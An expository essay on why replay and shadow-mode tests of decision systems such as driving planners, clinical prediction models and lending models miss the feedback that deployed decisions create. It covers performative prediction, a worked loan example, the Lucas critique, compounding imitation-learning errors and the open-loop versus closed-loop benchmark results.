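# Why open-loop and shadow-mode tests cannot see the feedback from deployed decisions

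## What open-loop and shadow-mode tests measure

Open-loop evaluation and shadow mode both test an automated decision system without carrying out its decisions. In open-loop evaluation, engineers run the system on recorded data, so its decisions cannot change the recorded inputs that follow. In shadow mode, the system runs on live inputs and logs its decisions while another system or a person acts. In closed-loop evaluation, by contrast, the system's decisions take effect, in a simulator or in the world, and determine its next inputs.

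Open-loop and shadow-mode tests are cheap and put almost nobody at risk. The system being tested cannot affect anything during the test, so the test measures it under conditions shaped by whatever was acting at the time. The incumbent is the system or person whose decisions take effect during the test, and the candidate is the system that may replace it.

### One decision, three tests

A driving planner is the part of self-driving software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into a path for the next few seconds. Suppose a woman is driving at 20 metres per second on a motorway when a van on the slip road signals to join. She holds her speed, but the candidate planner, given the same sensor readings, would brake gently and let the van in.

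An open-loop test uses a log of an earlier drive, which holds the driver's path, the images from her car's cameras and the tracks of the vehicles around her. Engineers feed the images to the candidate system and measure the distance between the path it outputs and the driver's, on average and at the end point. Many also check whether the candidate's path would have run into another vehicle's recorded position. If the driver held her speed and the candidate would have braked at one metre per second squared for three seconds, its path ends 4.5 metres short of hers, and the test records that distance as the end-point error. The next image still comes from where the driver went, so the candidate starts again from her position, as if it had never braked.

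Replay penalizes a planner for letting the van in, even though that may have been the better choice. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this penalty on valid alternatives among the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Another is that a replay puts the planner only in situations that an expert driver got into, so a planner can match the log closely and still be unable to recover from its own deviations. *WorkIng* (2026), which introduces a dataset of highway work zones, adds that the log fixes how far the car gets along its route. An overly cautious planner and an aggressive one therefore cover the same distance, so replay can't measure the trade-off between progress and safety. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes replay as inexpensive, reproducible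 and a good measure of how well a model fits recorded driving, and treats its scores as auxiliary evidence.

In shadow mode, the candidate runs on the car's own computer and processes the camera images live while the driver controls the car. The log records the images, the candidate's path, the time it took to compute, what the driver did and what happened next. Engineers measure how far the candidate's path departs from the driver's and check its predictions against any outcomes the log recorded. Tesla described such a programme in a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, as Automotive Testing Technology International reported in February 2018. Tesla ran features in the background on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, without letting them control the cars, and compared them with its existing driver-assistance system and with the drivers.

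In the motorway case, the driver holds her speed, the van drops in behind her, and the log records a disagreement. Because no gap opened, nobody can tell from the log whether the van would have taken it or whether the car behind would have braked in time. Shadow mode uses current inputs instead of old ones and runs on the real computer instead of a laboratory one, but the candidate's decision still has no effect on its next input, just as in replay.

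In a closed-loop test, the candidate planner controls the car. When the car slows, the van moves into the gap that opens, and the planner's next image shows a van close ahead that it must respond to. The test log records this whole sequence, and engineers score the results on collisions, progress along the route, broken traffic rules and harsh braking. *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out that a path that looks reasonable against a previously recorded log may turn out differently in a closed-loop test, because the planner must repeatedly replan in a scene that responds to it.

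The physical difference between the last two tests can be very small. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a "ghost mode", in which the sensors and computers run but have no connection to the actuators, and an autonomous mode, in which the software steers and a safety driver can override it. Simulators make the step safer, though a simulated test may close the loop only partway. In *DriveE2E* (2025), for instance, the simulator generates what the test car sees from its own position, while the other road users follow recorded tracks and do not react to it. The van in such a test would drive its recorded line whether or not a gap had opened. (The main driving benchmarks differ a good deal on this point.)

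Other fields run much the same sequence under other names. Hospitals call the middle step a silent trial, which *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) defines as evaluating a model on new patients in real time while clinicians cannot see its predictions. The closed-loop counterpart is a study in which clinicians can see them. In finance, paper trading means recording the orders a strategy would have placed at live prices without sending them to the market, so the record leaves out any price movement the real orders would have caused. In software, *Shadow mode deployments* (nlathia) recommends building any decision-making component with three settings: off, on and shadow. In the shadow setting, the component does all its work and logs every decision, then returns a default value as though it were off.

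### What shadow mode is good for

Shadow mode exposes some problems that have little to do with the quality of the decisions. Software crashes, takes too long, returns output the next program cannot read, or waits for an input that never arrives. Recorded data, which someone has usually cleaned, hides many of these problems. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) lists technical reliability, delay, data compatibility, potential failure modes and diagnostic performance on incoming cases among the things a silent deployment can assess under routine conditions. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* adds the volume of alerts, which can make a system impractical to run even if each alert is defensible.

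Errors on real inputs can be much larger than a retrospective test suggests. Kwong and colleagues tested a model that used infants' kidney ultrasound images to predict which swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-back images from the original dataset, its AUC was 0.90. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so guessing gives 0.50.) From August to December 2020 they ran it silently on 523 kidneys from new patients, and the AUC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney as obstructed at its working threshold.

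The team first suspected the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them brought the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining on the combined data, the model reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial, although it still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys. Shadow mode worked well here because it exposed a fault that replaying the original dataset would not have found, and no clinician saw the faulty predictions.

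Because nobody acts on the candidate's output, shadow mode also measures how well it predicts outcomes under the incumbent, without its predictions affecting those outcomes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted, on admission, how long each child would stay. The hospital stored its predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians, and the researchers then compared them with the actual stays. Had staff seen the predictions, they might have planned discharges around them. When there is no recorded outcome to compare with a prediction, people can judge the prediction themselves. Before letting text classifiers trigger automatic replies to customers, nlathia's team ran them in shadow mode and had staff check a sample of the decisions, which gave the team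 error rates on current conversations within days.

Disagreement with the incumbent is the easiest signal to collect, since it needs no outcome and no reviewer. *identifying real world problems with automated vehicles* measures how the system's steering differs from the human driver's. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes shadow modules that also check the software's own results for oddities, such as objects that do not match between cameras, detections that flicker or vanish, and obstacles that the system detected but did not try to avoid. Engineers use these flags to find the few seconds of driving to look at. They cannot tell from a flag alone who was right, since even a candidate that is better than the incumbent must disagree with it somewhere.

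Practice often falls short of this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 qualifying studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against a clinical ground truth on site.

### What shadow mode holds fixed

A well-run shadow test still leaves four things as the incumbent made them.

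- The candidate's own next inputs. Each new image comes from the path the driver took. A planner that drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb every second never sees the kerb getting closer, because the driver keeps returning it to the middle of the lane.

- The outcomes of the cases it judges. Hospitals use models to predict which patients will return soon after discharge, so that staff can follow up the risky ones. In a silent trial there is no follow-up, the patient comes back, and the prediction counts as correct. In live use the follow-up may work, and the same prediction then counts as a false alarm. Even the "correct answer" can be the incumbent's. In the kidney trial it was whether the child went on to have surgery, which clinicians decided without seeing the model. A surgeon who had seen a high score might have operated on a borderline case and thereby made the score correct.

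- The behaviour of other people and machines. The van driver responds to the car in front of him, and that car is following its human driver. Clinicians cannot come to rely on an output they never see. Patients cannot adapt to it either, whereas Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the research on such feedback, imagine patients exaggerating their symptoms once they know that a high-risk label brings extra care.

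- The data that will train the next version. Fybish and Susnjak give the case of lending, where a model's decisions can leave later data with nothing but approved loans. During a shadow test the incumbent does the approving. The candidate, once live, would approve other people, and its successor would learn from them.

Running the test for longer does not help with any of these. A sample of billions of miles, the figure in Tesla's letter, can make the measured rate of disagreement very precise. But no car acts on a shadowed feature at any point in the test, so the sample contains no instance of traffic responding to it. Yousef and colleagues similarly write that silent deployment in pathology can suggest hypotheses about workload, clinical decisions and patient outcomes, but that establishing an effect on them requires an evaluation in which pathologists see the output.

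### Performative effects and ordinary drift

Open-loop and shadow-mode tests miss performative effects, which are changes in the data or the environment caused by acting on a system's predictions or decisions. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which opens with the example of a bank. The bank's model predicts that a loan applicant has a high risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The paper's other examples include traffic forecasts that alter traffic and stock-price predictions that drive trading and move prices.

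In shadow mode, the candidate model's predictions don't affect the interest rates the bank charges. Suppose the candidate rates an applicant as risky and the incumbent does not. The bank charges her a low rate, she repays, and the test counts the candidate's prediction as an error. Once the bank acts on the candidate's predictions, it will charge similar applicants higher rates, and more of them will default. The candidate will look more accurate in use than it did in the test, and some borrowers will be worse off. The readmission model will look less accurate in use than in the test, because acting on a correct prediction can prevent the readmission. A shadow test can therefore overstate or understate a candidate's accuracy in use, and knowing that a performative effect exists is not enough to determine which.

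Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish exogenous drift, which comes from outside, from endogenous drift, which results from deploying the model. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital runs. A system that sorts patients by urgency may itself change who arrives and when, and that change is performative. The two kinds of drift differ in whether the data would have changed in the same way if nobody had acted on the model.

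Shadow mode copes well with changes that come from outside. It runs on current inputs, so a younger set of patients or a new image format reaches the candidate as it would in live use. This is how the kidney team found its fault. The candidate's own performative effects cannot appear, because nobody has acted on its output, but the incumbent's effects are already in the log. For example, a bank's repayment records reflect the interest rates that its present model led it to charge, and a candidate tested on those records is evaluated as if the effects of those rates were facts about the borrowers. Perdomo and colleagues centre their theory on this dependence of data on the acting model, which they call the distribution map.

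The usual response to either kind of drift is retraining, which means fitting a new model to recent data and replacing the old model with it. If the drift is performative, the recent data already reflect the old model's effects, and deploying the new model changes the data again.

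## The missing quantity in a shadow score

A bank needs to know how large a candidate model's errors will be once its predictions set interest rates, but a shadow test measures those errors while the current model sets the rates. Perdomo and colleagues gave formulas for both quantities, and comparing them shows exactly what a shadow test leaves out.

### Deployed loss and shadow score

In the theory, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The distribution map, D, assigns each model θ a distribution of data, D(θ), which describes how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs when somebody acts on that model. For the bank, the features are what it knows about an applicant, such as her income and past debts, and the outcome is whether she repays. The model can affect both, since an applicant who learns what raises her score can change her finances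 accordingly.

Perdomo and colleagues assume only that a model changes the data in the same way every time, so that deploying it in March and again in October produces the same distribution. They do not specify how the change happens. D(θ) describes the data after they have settled and does not include how long that takes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that traffic may settle within hours of a change in navigation software, while borrowers may take years to adapt to a new lending model. The idea behind D(θ) also applies to a human incumbent, who has no parameters, because it requires only the data that arise while she makes the decisions. The motorway log, for instance, is a sample from the distribution that the woman's driving produces.

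A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ predicted a single case z, and lower is better. A model's deployed loss is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The theory calls this performative risk:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula, because it makes the predictions and also shapes the data. In a shadow test, two different models fill those places. The incumbent, θ₀, shapes the data and the candidate, θ₁, makes the predictions that engineers score. The result is the shadow score, which the theory calls decoupled performative risk:

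DPR(θ₀, θ₁) = the average of ℓ(z; θ₁) over cases z drawn from D(θ₀)

Perdomo and colleagues write the model that shaped the data (the incumbent) before the model being scored (the candidate). Some later papers, including the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues, use the opposite order, so anyone copying a formula between papers can easily swap the two.

As a shadow log grows, the candidate's average loss on it settles at DPR(θ₀, θ₁). The decision to deploy depends on PR(θ₁), which is an average over cases that do not exist yet. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, connect the two with an identity:

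PR(θ₁) = DPR(θ₀, θ₁) + [PR(θ₁) − DPR(θ₀, θ₁)]

It is a tautology, as they say, but it separates two ways a model can reach a low deployed loss. The model can predict well under present conditions, which they call learning, or its deployment can shift the data to a distribution on which its errors are smaller, which they call steering. The shadow score measures only learning, and the term in brackets is entirely steering.

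Shadow scores are attractive partly because engineers can use one log to score any number of models. The recorded cases are the same whichever model is being scored, so no model's score includes the effect of deploying it.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a coin whose bias depends on what the model predicts about it. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, retell the example as a story about loans. Each applicant has one feature, X, equal to +1 or −1. Say that +1 means a steady salary. The outcome, Y, is 1 if she repays and 0 if she defaults. The model predicts a repayment chance of 1/2 + θX, so its single parameter θ determines how far apart it places the two groups. The true chance is

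P(Y = 1) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the part of the difference between the groups that does not depend on the model, and ε is the strength of the feedback. Suppose a good score brings an applicant both a lower interest rate, which makes repayment easier, and a larger loan, which makes it harder. Then ε is positive if the rate matters more, and the predictions partly fulfil themselves, but it is negative if the size of the loan matters more, and they partly defeat themselves. The bank may not know which effect is larger.

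The loss is the squared difference between outcome and prediction, (Y − 1/2 − θ₁X)². To average it, write W for Y − 1/2. W is either +1/2 or −1/2, so W² is always 1/4, and X² is always 1. Expanding the square gives

(W − θ₁X)² = 1/4 − 2θ₁WX + θ₁²

Only the middle term varies from case to case. While the incumbent θ₀ is in use, the average of W for a given X is (μ + εθ₀)X, so the average of WX is μ + εθ₀. The shadow score is therefore

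DPR(θ₀, θ₁) = 1/4 − 2(μ + εθ₀)θ₁ + θ₁²

When the bank deploys the candidate, θ₁ takes the place of θ₀ in the repayment chance:

PR(θ₁) = 1/4 − 2(μ + εθ₁)θ₁ + θ₁²

Subtracting the shadow score from the deployed loss leaves

PR(θ₁) − DPR(θ₀, θ₁) = −2ε(θ₁ − θ₀)θ₁

Now let μ be 0.2 and the incumbent be θ₀ = 0, a model that predicts one half for everyone. Under this incumbent, 70% of applicants with a salary and 30% of those without one repay. The candidate θ₁ = 0.2 predicts exactly those rates, while θ₁ = 0.4 predicts 90% and 10%.

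| Model | Shadow score | Deployed loss if ε = +0.25 | Deployed loss if ε = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Candidate, 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Candidate, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

On the shadow scores, the bank would choose 0.2. The other candidate only ties with an incumbent that cannot tell one applicant from another.

If ε is +0.25, that choice is wrong. Deploying 0.4 moves the repayment rates to 80% and 20%, and the model's deployed loss is 0.17, against 0.19 for its rival. Its predictions are off by ten percentage points and its rival's by five, but its loss is lower because outcomes at 80% and 20% are less random than outcomes at 75% and 25%, and squared loss penalizes randomness as well as error. Deployed loss is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.4 here, although repeated retraining would settle at about 0.27. The low loss does not help applicants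 without a salary, whose repayment rate has dropped from 30% to 20%.

If ε is −0.25, deploying 0.4 brings the two groups closer, to 60% and 40%, but the model still predicts 90% and 10%. Its loss is 0.33, which is worse than predicting one half for everybody. The shadow ranking of the two candidates happens to be right here, but the shadow scores understate how much worse 0.4 is.

Feedback weaker than 0.25 can still change the decision. Deploying 0.4 gives a loss of 0.25 − 0.32ε, which is better than the incumbent's for any positive ε and worse for any negative ε. It also becomes better than the other candidate's once ε exceeds one sixth.

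### Why more shadow data cannot help

The bank could choose correctly if it knew ε, but it cannot learn ε from the log. The feedback enters the repayment chance as εθX, which is zero while the incumbent θ₀ = 0 is in use, so the chance is 1/2 + 0.2X in both worlds. Any log is therefore exactly as probable if ε is +0.25 as if it is −0.25, and no calculation on the log can tell the two apart. After a million applicants, the sampling error in the shadow score of 0.4 is about 0.0004, but the two possible deployed losses are still 0.16 apart.

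This also holds when the incumbent treats people differently. Suppose the incumbent is θ₀ = 0.2, and the bank observes repayment rates of 75% and 25%. The log then fixes the sum μ + 0.2ε at 0.25, which is one equation with two unknowns. Both μ = 0.2 with ε = +0.25 and μ = 0.3 with ε = −0.25 fit it equally well. The candidate 0.4 has a shadow score of 0.21 in both cases, but its deployed loss is 0.17 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The incumbent's own loss is 0.19 in both, so switching would reduce the loss in the first case and increase it in the second.

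*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) contains a general version of this result. It examines whether past data can show what would happen to a person who received a different prediction, when predictions influence outcomes but leave people's features unchanged. In general, they cannot if the acting model always gives the same prediction for the same features. An analyst can then attribute the whole outcome to the features and fit the data as well as if she had separated out the effect of the prediction. The paper compares this to fitting a regression on two perfectly correlated variables. There are exceptions, for instance when the acting model's predictions contain some randomness.

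In shadow mode the log also contains the candidate model's predictions, but they don't supply the missing variation, because nobody used them to set an interest rate. They are calculated from features the bank already had.

Data from a second model in use would help. If the bank had also acted on θ = 0.2 for a while, and μ had not changed, the change in repayment rates would give ε directly. Such data are scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that real deployments would reveal the distribution map only at the models somebody tried, and that collecting the data could be very expensive or unethical. They know of no real-world dataset of this kind. Researchers mostly use distribution maps they made up, sometimes on top of real records. Their results show that a gap can be large, but give little evidence of how large gaps usually are.

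### When the gap vanishes

The gap in the coin example, −2ε(θ₁ − θ₀)θ₁, is zero if ε is zero. Acting on the predictions then has no effect on the data, so the shadow score equals the deployed loss. This is true of a model that looks for broken bones in X-rays, because its prediction doesn't change whether a bone is broken. It is nearly true of a trader whose orders are too small to move the price.

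The gap is also zero if the candidate always makes the same decisions as the incumbent. Engineers often rewrite a system to run faster without changing its decisions. If the old and new versions agree on every case in the shadow log, and would continue to agree after deployment, the world has no new behaviour to respond to. Shadow mode is most reliable for a candidate that changes no decisions, and the gap can grow as the candidate's decisions move away from the incumbent's.

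(The coin has one more zero, at θ₁ = 0. A model that predicts one half for everyone has a loss of 1/4 whatever happens.)

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a similar result for a candidate fitted to the incumbent's data, in a setting where each outcome shifts in proportion to the prediction. The gap is zero only if the predictions have no effect or the two models predict the same for everyone. In their setting the feedback can only raise the loss above its shadow value, whereas in the coin example it lowered the loss for the prediction 0.2 from 0.21 to 0.19. The results differ because the noise in their setting does not depend on the prediction, so a shift in outcomes can only move them away from what the candidate learned to predict. The coin's outcomes are yes or no, and they become less random as the chance of a yes moves towards 0 or 1. The direction of the gap depends on details like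 these, so a rule such as "expect it to do a little worse live" does not hold in general.

An institution can also close the gap by concealing its model. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study an institution that publishes one model and secretly decides with another. If people respond only to the published model, the data depend only on that model, and the secret model's real loss is the decoupled risk. The researchers worry that institutions can profit from this at their customers' expense. Concealment works only for responses that depend on what people believe about the model. It doesn't stop a higher interest rate from increasing a borrower's payments.

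### The Lucas critique

Economists had a similar dispute in the 1970s. Governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Economists estimated a model's equations from past data, fed in the tax rates or money growth each policy called for, and simulated the results. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such simulations could not, even in principle, provide useful information about what the policies would do.

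His reason was that the equations summarize decisions by households and firms. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and those expectations depend on the policy in force. A new policy therefore changes the equations, but the simulations hold them fixed.

One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, in which higher inflation goes with higher output and lower unemployment. In his model, each seller sees the price of her own goods but not the general price level. When her price rises faster than she expected, she cannot tell whether demand for her goods has grown or all prices are rising, so she produces a little more. Output therefore rises above its trend when inflation is higher than people expected. For example, suppose inflation averages 2% and each extra point raises output by 0.5%. A year of 5% inflation then brings output 1.5% above trend. An economist with decades of such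 data would find a stable trade-off and might advise the government to hold inflation at 5% permanently. But sellers would come to expect 5%, and output would return to trend.

The errors can be large. Earlier researchers had estimated how an investment tax credit affects firms' equipment purchases, assuming that firms regard the credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to lapse has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. He calculated that its effect on the amount of equipment firms want would be about 4.5 times the usual estimate, though he thought allowing for delays would lower the figure somewhat.

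Lucas was concerned with the difference between the economy's true structure before and after a change of policy, not with errors in how economists had estimated their equations. This difference corresponds to the one between D(θ₀) and D(θ₁). He therefore called policy comparisons made with the models he was criticizing "invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period", even though he praised their short-term forecasts. The same objection applies to a shadow score, however precisely it is measured.

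The two arguments explain the change differently. Lucas's depends on people adjusting to the policy they expect, while in the loan example nobody needs to know that a model exists. Economists have themselves broadened the critique in this direction. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) argues that statistical relationships may shift after a policy change for reasons other than expectations. Lucas could use his theory of how people form expectations to work out which way the Phillips curve would move. The distribution map D(θ) covers the other reasons too, but it comes with no such theory, so the bank doesn't know even the sign of ε.

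Another difference, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, is that macroeconomics has a single central forecast, while machine learning gives each person a separate prediction. A government cannot hold inflation at 2% and 5% at once to compare the results, but a bank makes thousands of separate decisions and could, at least in principle, handle some of them differently to make such a comparison.

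Making a model more elaborate does not by itself escape the critique. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the models Lucas criticized were already dynamic: they tracked how the economy changes over time. A new policy undermines the data from which people learned the model. The same worry applies to a traffic simulator in which other cars react to the vehicle under test, if its designers learned those reactions from logs of human driving.

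Some economists think Lucas went too far. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) treats his critique as an identification problem, in which policy and the economy affect each other and the data alone cannot separate the two effects. On this view, he was wrong to suggest that the problem is insoluble in principle. A suitable source of outside variation would solve it, though such sources are hard to find in macroeconomic data. The loan example supports this reading. The bank had one equation with two unknowns, and variation in the model it acted on would have supplied another equation.

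Another defence is that small changes are safe. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) concedes that its own method is subject to the Lucas critique, and cites a 2003 argument by Leeper and Zha that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy. Lucas had already rejected the broader hope that the equations would shift slowly enough for short-run predictions to hold, pointing out that an openly temporary tax surcharge changes spending habits at once. The defence is partly sound for shadow tests, since the gap shrinks as the candidate approaches the incumbent. But Leeper and Zha's argument relies on people being slow to notice, and many performative effects do not depend on anyone noticing. A borrower whose interest rate goes up has less money after her first monthly payment, whether or not she learns that the bank has changed its model.

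## When a system's actions change its own next inputs

A car's steering changes its next camera image within a fraction of a second, even if nobody else on the road responds, whereas borrowers may take months or years to respond to a lending model.

Suppose a planner learned to steer by copying recorded human drivers, who nearly always kept to the middle of the lane. On a gentle bend it steers slightly too little, and the car ends up twenty centimetres further out than it would with a human driver. The next image shows the lane markings from an angle that is rare in the recordings, so the planner is more likely to steer wrongly again. That takes the car further out, where the view is rarer still. Yang and colleagues use this kind of lane-centring error, which grows until the car leaves the road, to explain why copying recorded driving is not enough. In a replay of the same bend, the errors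 would not build on one another.

### How errors compound

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's decisions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how badly the system can do once it acts for itself. Let e be the error rate measured in replay, which is the chance that the learner decides differently from the expert in a situation the expert encountered. Over T decisions, the average number of errors in replay is eT. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, the learner's total cost when it acts can exceed the expert's by as much as eT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, add that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost grows with the square of T.

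The square comes from counting the steps that an error spoils. The chance of a first error at step t is roughly e. If the learner never recovers, that error spoils all T − t + 1 steps from t to the end. Summing e(T − t + 1) over all the steps gives eT(T + 1)/2, or about eT²/2.

For example, a planner might make ten decisions a second and have an error rate of 0.001 in the situations the human driver encountered. The table compares its expected number of wrong decisions in replay with the number in two possible cases where it controls the car. In one, every decision after the first error is also wrong, because the images no longer resemble the training data. In the other, the planner gets back on course after five wrong decisions.

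| Length of drive | Decisions | Wrong in replay | Wrong in control, no recovery | Wrong in control, recovery after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 1.0 | 368 | 5.0 |

Doubling the drive from 10 to 20 seconds doubles the replay count but almost quadruples the number of wrong decisions without recovery. By 100 seconds the growth has slowed, because a planner that makes 1,000 decisions cannot get more than 1,000 wrong. The bound, eT², is also 1,000 by then, so it rules nothing out. It is a worst case and doesn't predict what a particular planner will do.

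The replay column is the same whether or not the planner can recover. A tester who sees 0.1 errors in ten seconds can't tell whether to expect 0.5 or 4.9 on the road, because the log contains no moment when the planner was off course and had to get back. In the notation of the previous section, replay estimates DPR(driver, planner) and leaves out the term that equals the difference between the columns.

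Ross and colleagues also prove a more favourable result. If one wrong decision, with the expert taking over immediately afterwards, adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the drive, then the learner's extra cost is at most ueT, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. On a wide, dry road u is small, because a good driver can quickly correct a small steering error. But e here is the learner's error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into, which neither a replay nor a shadow log contains.

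Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, first trains a learner on the expert's own driving. The learner then drives, and the expert states what she would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds her answers to the data, trains a new learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier approaches. Yang and colleagues trace several current methods for refining driving planners back to this idea.

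### Open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan

To find out whether real planners behave more like the fourth column of the table or the fifth, researchers have mostly given the same planners an open-loop test and a closed-loop test and compared the rankings.

NuPlan was the first public benchmark to allow this on real driving data. It combines 1,500 hours of recorded driving from four cities with a simulator. *NuPlan* (2021), the paper that introduced it, argued that drift makes open-loop results hard to trust beyond three to eight seconds. Its example was a car halfway through overtaking. The car should carry on or pull back in depending on what the other vehicles do next, but in a replay they do the same thing whichever it chooses.

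In the 2023 nuPlan planning challenge, the top-ranked method in the open-loop part performed poorly in closed loop (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*). The overall winner was a very simple planner. Its designers had got their best open-loop results from a model that was given only the centre line of the lane ahead, with no information about other vehicles. Such a model can match a human driver's path closely, since most drivers follow their lane most of the time, but it would drive into a stopped lorry.

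*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found the same split among its baseline planners. The planners trained on human driving excelled in open loop, while a planner based on a simple hand-written rule had the highest closed-loop scores. The paper attributes this to the unfamiliar situations that a learned planner's actions lead to, and reports that the usual remedies, such as adding artificially altered examples to the training data, did not remove the problem.

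### Better open-loop metrics

One reply to these results is that the problem is the metric, not open-loop testing itself. Distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure of driving, so a better measure might predict closed-loop performance without requiring a full simulation. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark based on this idea.

In NAVSIM, a planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along that path while the other road users follow their recorded tracks. The score is zero if the car leaves the drivable area or causes a collision with another road user. Otherwise it is mainly a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, with weights of 5, 5 and 2. On the motorway, a planner that braked gently for the van might lose a little of its progress score, but it would not be penalised for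 differing from the human driver.

NAVSIM also excludes easy scenes. In the older nuScenes dataset, about three quarters of the scenes are trivial straight driving, and models given only the car's own past motion can get top scores. A car that kept a constant speed and heading scored 79% on NAVSIM's measure before the easy scenes were removed and 22% after, while human drivers scored 91% before and 95% after.

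To check the new score, the designers ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners through 396 scenarios in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, for 15 seconds each. For all five types of planner, the NAVSIM score tracked the closed-loop result better than nuPlan's distance-based score did. Agreement improved when they shortened the closed-loop runs to four seconds, and again when the planners replanned twice a second instead of ten times. Both results would be expected if errors build up over a run, though the shorter runs are also closer in length to the open-loop test.

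This is good evidence that the choice of metric matters, because both scores were tested on the same planners. It is more limited as evidence about deployment, for two reasons. The planners received perfect information about their surroundings instead of camera images. And in the main comparison, the closed-loop simulator also replayed recorded traffic, so the new score was predicting the result of a test in which other road users did not react. Using reactive traffic made little difference to the agreement between the scores, although that traffic followed a simple rule. The NAVSIM paper warns that a high score does not always mean a high closed-loop score, and recommends using a full simulator as well.

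Wang and colleagues tested the reply more rigorously by comparing NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator that generates its own camera images and traffic. They collected published results for 15 planners and ran no new tests. Eight of the planners had complete results on both benchmarks.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
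|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.90. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the older distance measure on a set of seven planners. Comparing these results does not isolate the effect of the better metric, because only three planners appear in both sets and the driving scores come from different versions of the closed-loop rules. Still, 0.90 is high, so open-loop scores do provide some information about closed-loop driving.

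With eight planners, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from three planners at the bottom of both rankings. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation drops to 0.60, and three of the ten possible pairs are in the wrong order. Engineers choosing a candidate are usually comparing planners that are all fairly good, so the lower correlation is more relevant to them. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because one planner's driving score can vary by about five points between runs.

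SafeDrive is the clearest mismatch. It has the best NAVSIM scores of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, but it comes fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues think it loses points for driving too cautiously and slowly, but their data fit this explanation poorly. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt both move ahead of SafeDrive in the closed-loop ranking despite lower NAVSIM scores for progress. By the paper's own description, the version of the rules used for the driving scores also counts slow driving separately. The reason for SafeDrive's drop is therefore still unknown. Reweighting the NAVSIM measures won't fix the mismatch either, because Wang and colleagues found no simple combination that raised the correlation above 0.90.

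Wang and colleagues also describe a "snowball effect", in which a small bias could grow over a longer drive even without any strange camera views. A planner that is slightly slow for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score. Over several minutes, the same slowness makes it miss a green light and wait through the whole red phase, and it may eventually run out of time. They offer this effect as a possible explanation for the remaining gap. A four-second test could not measure it with any metric.

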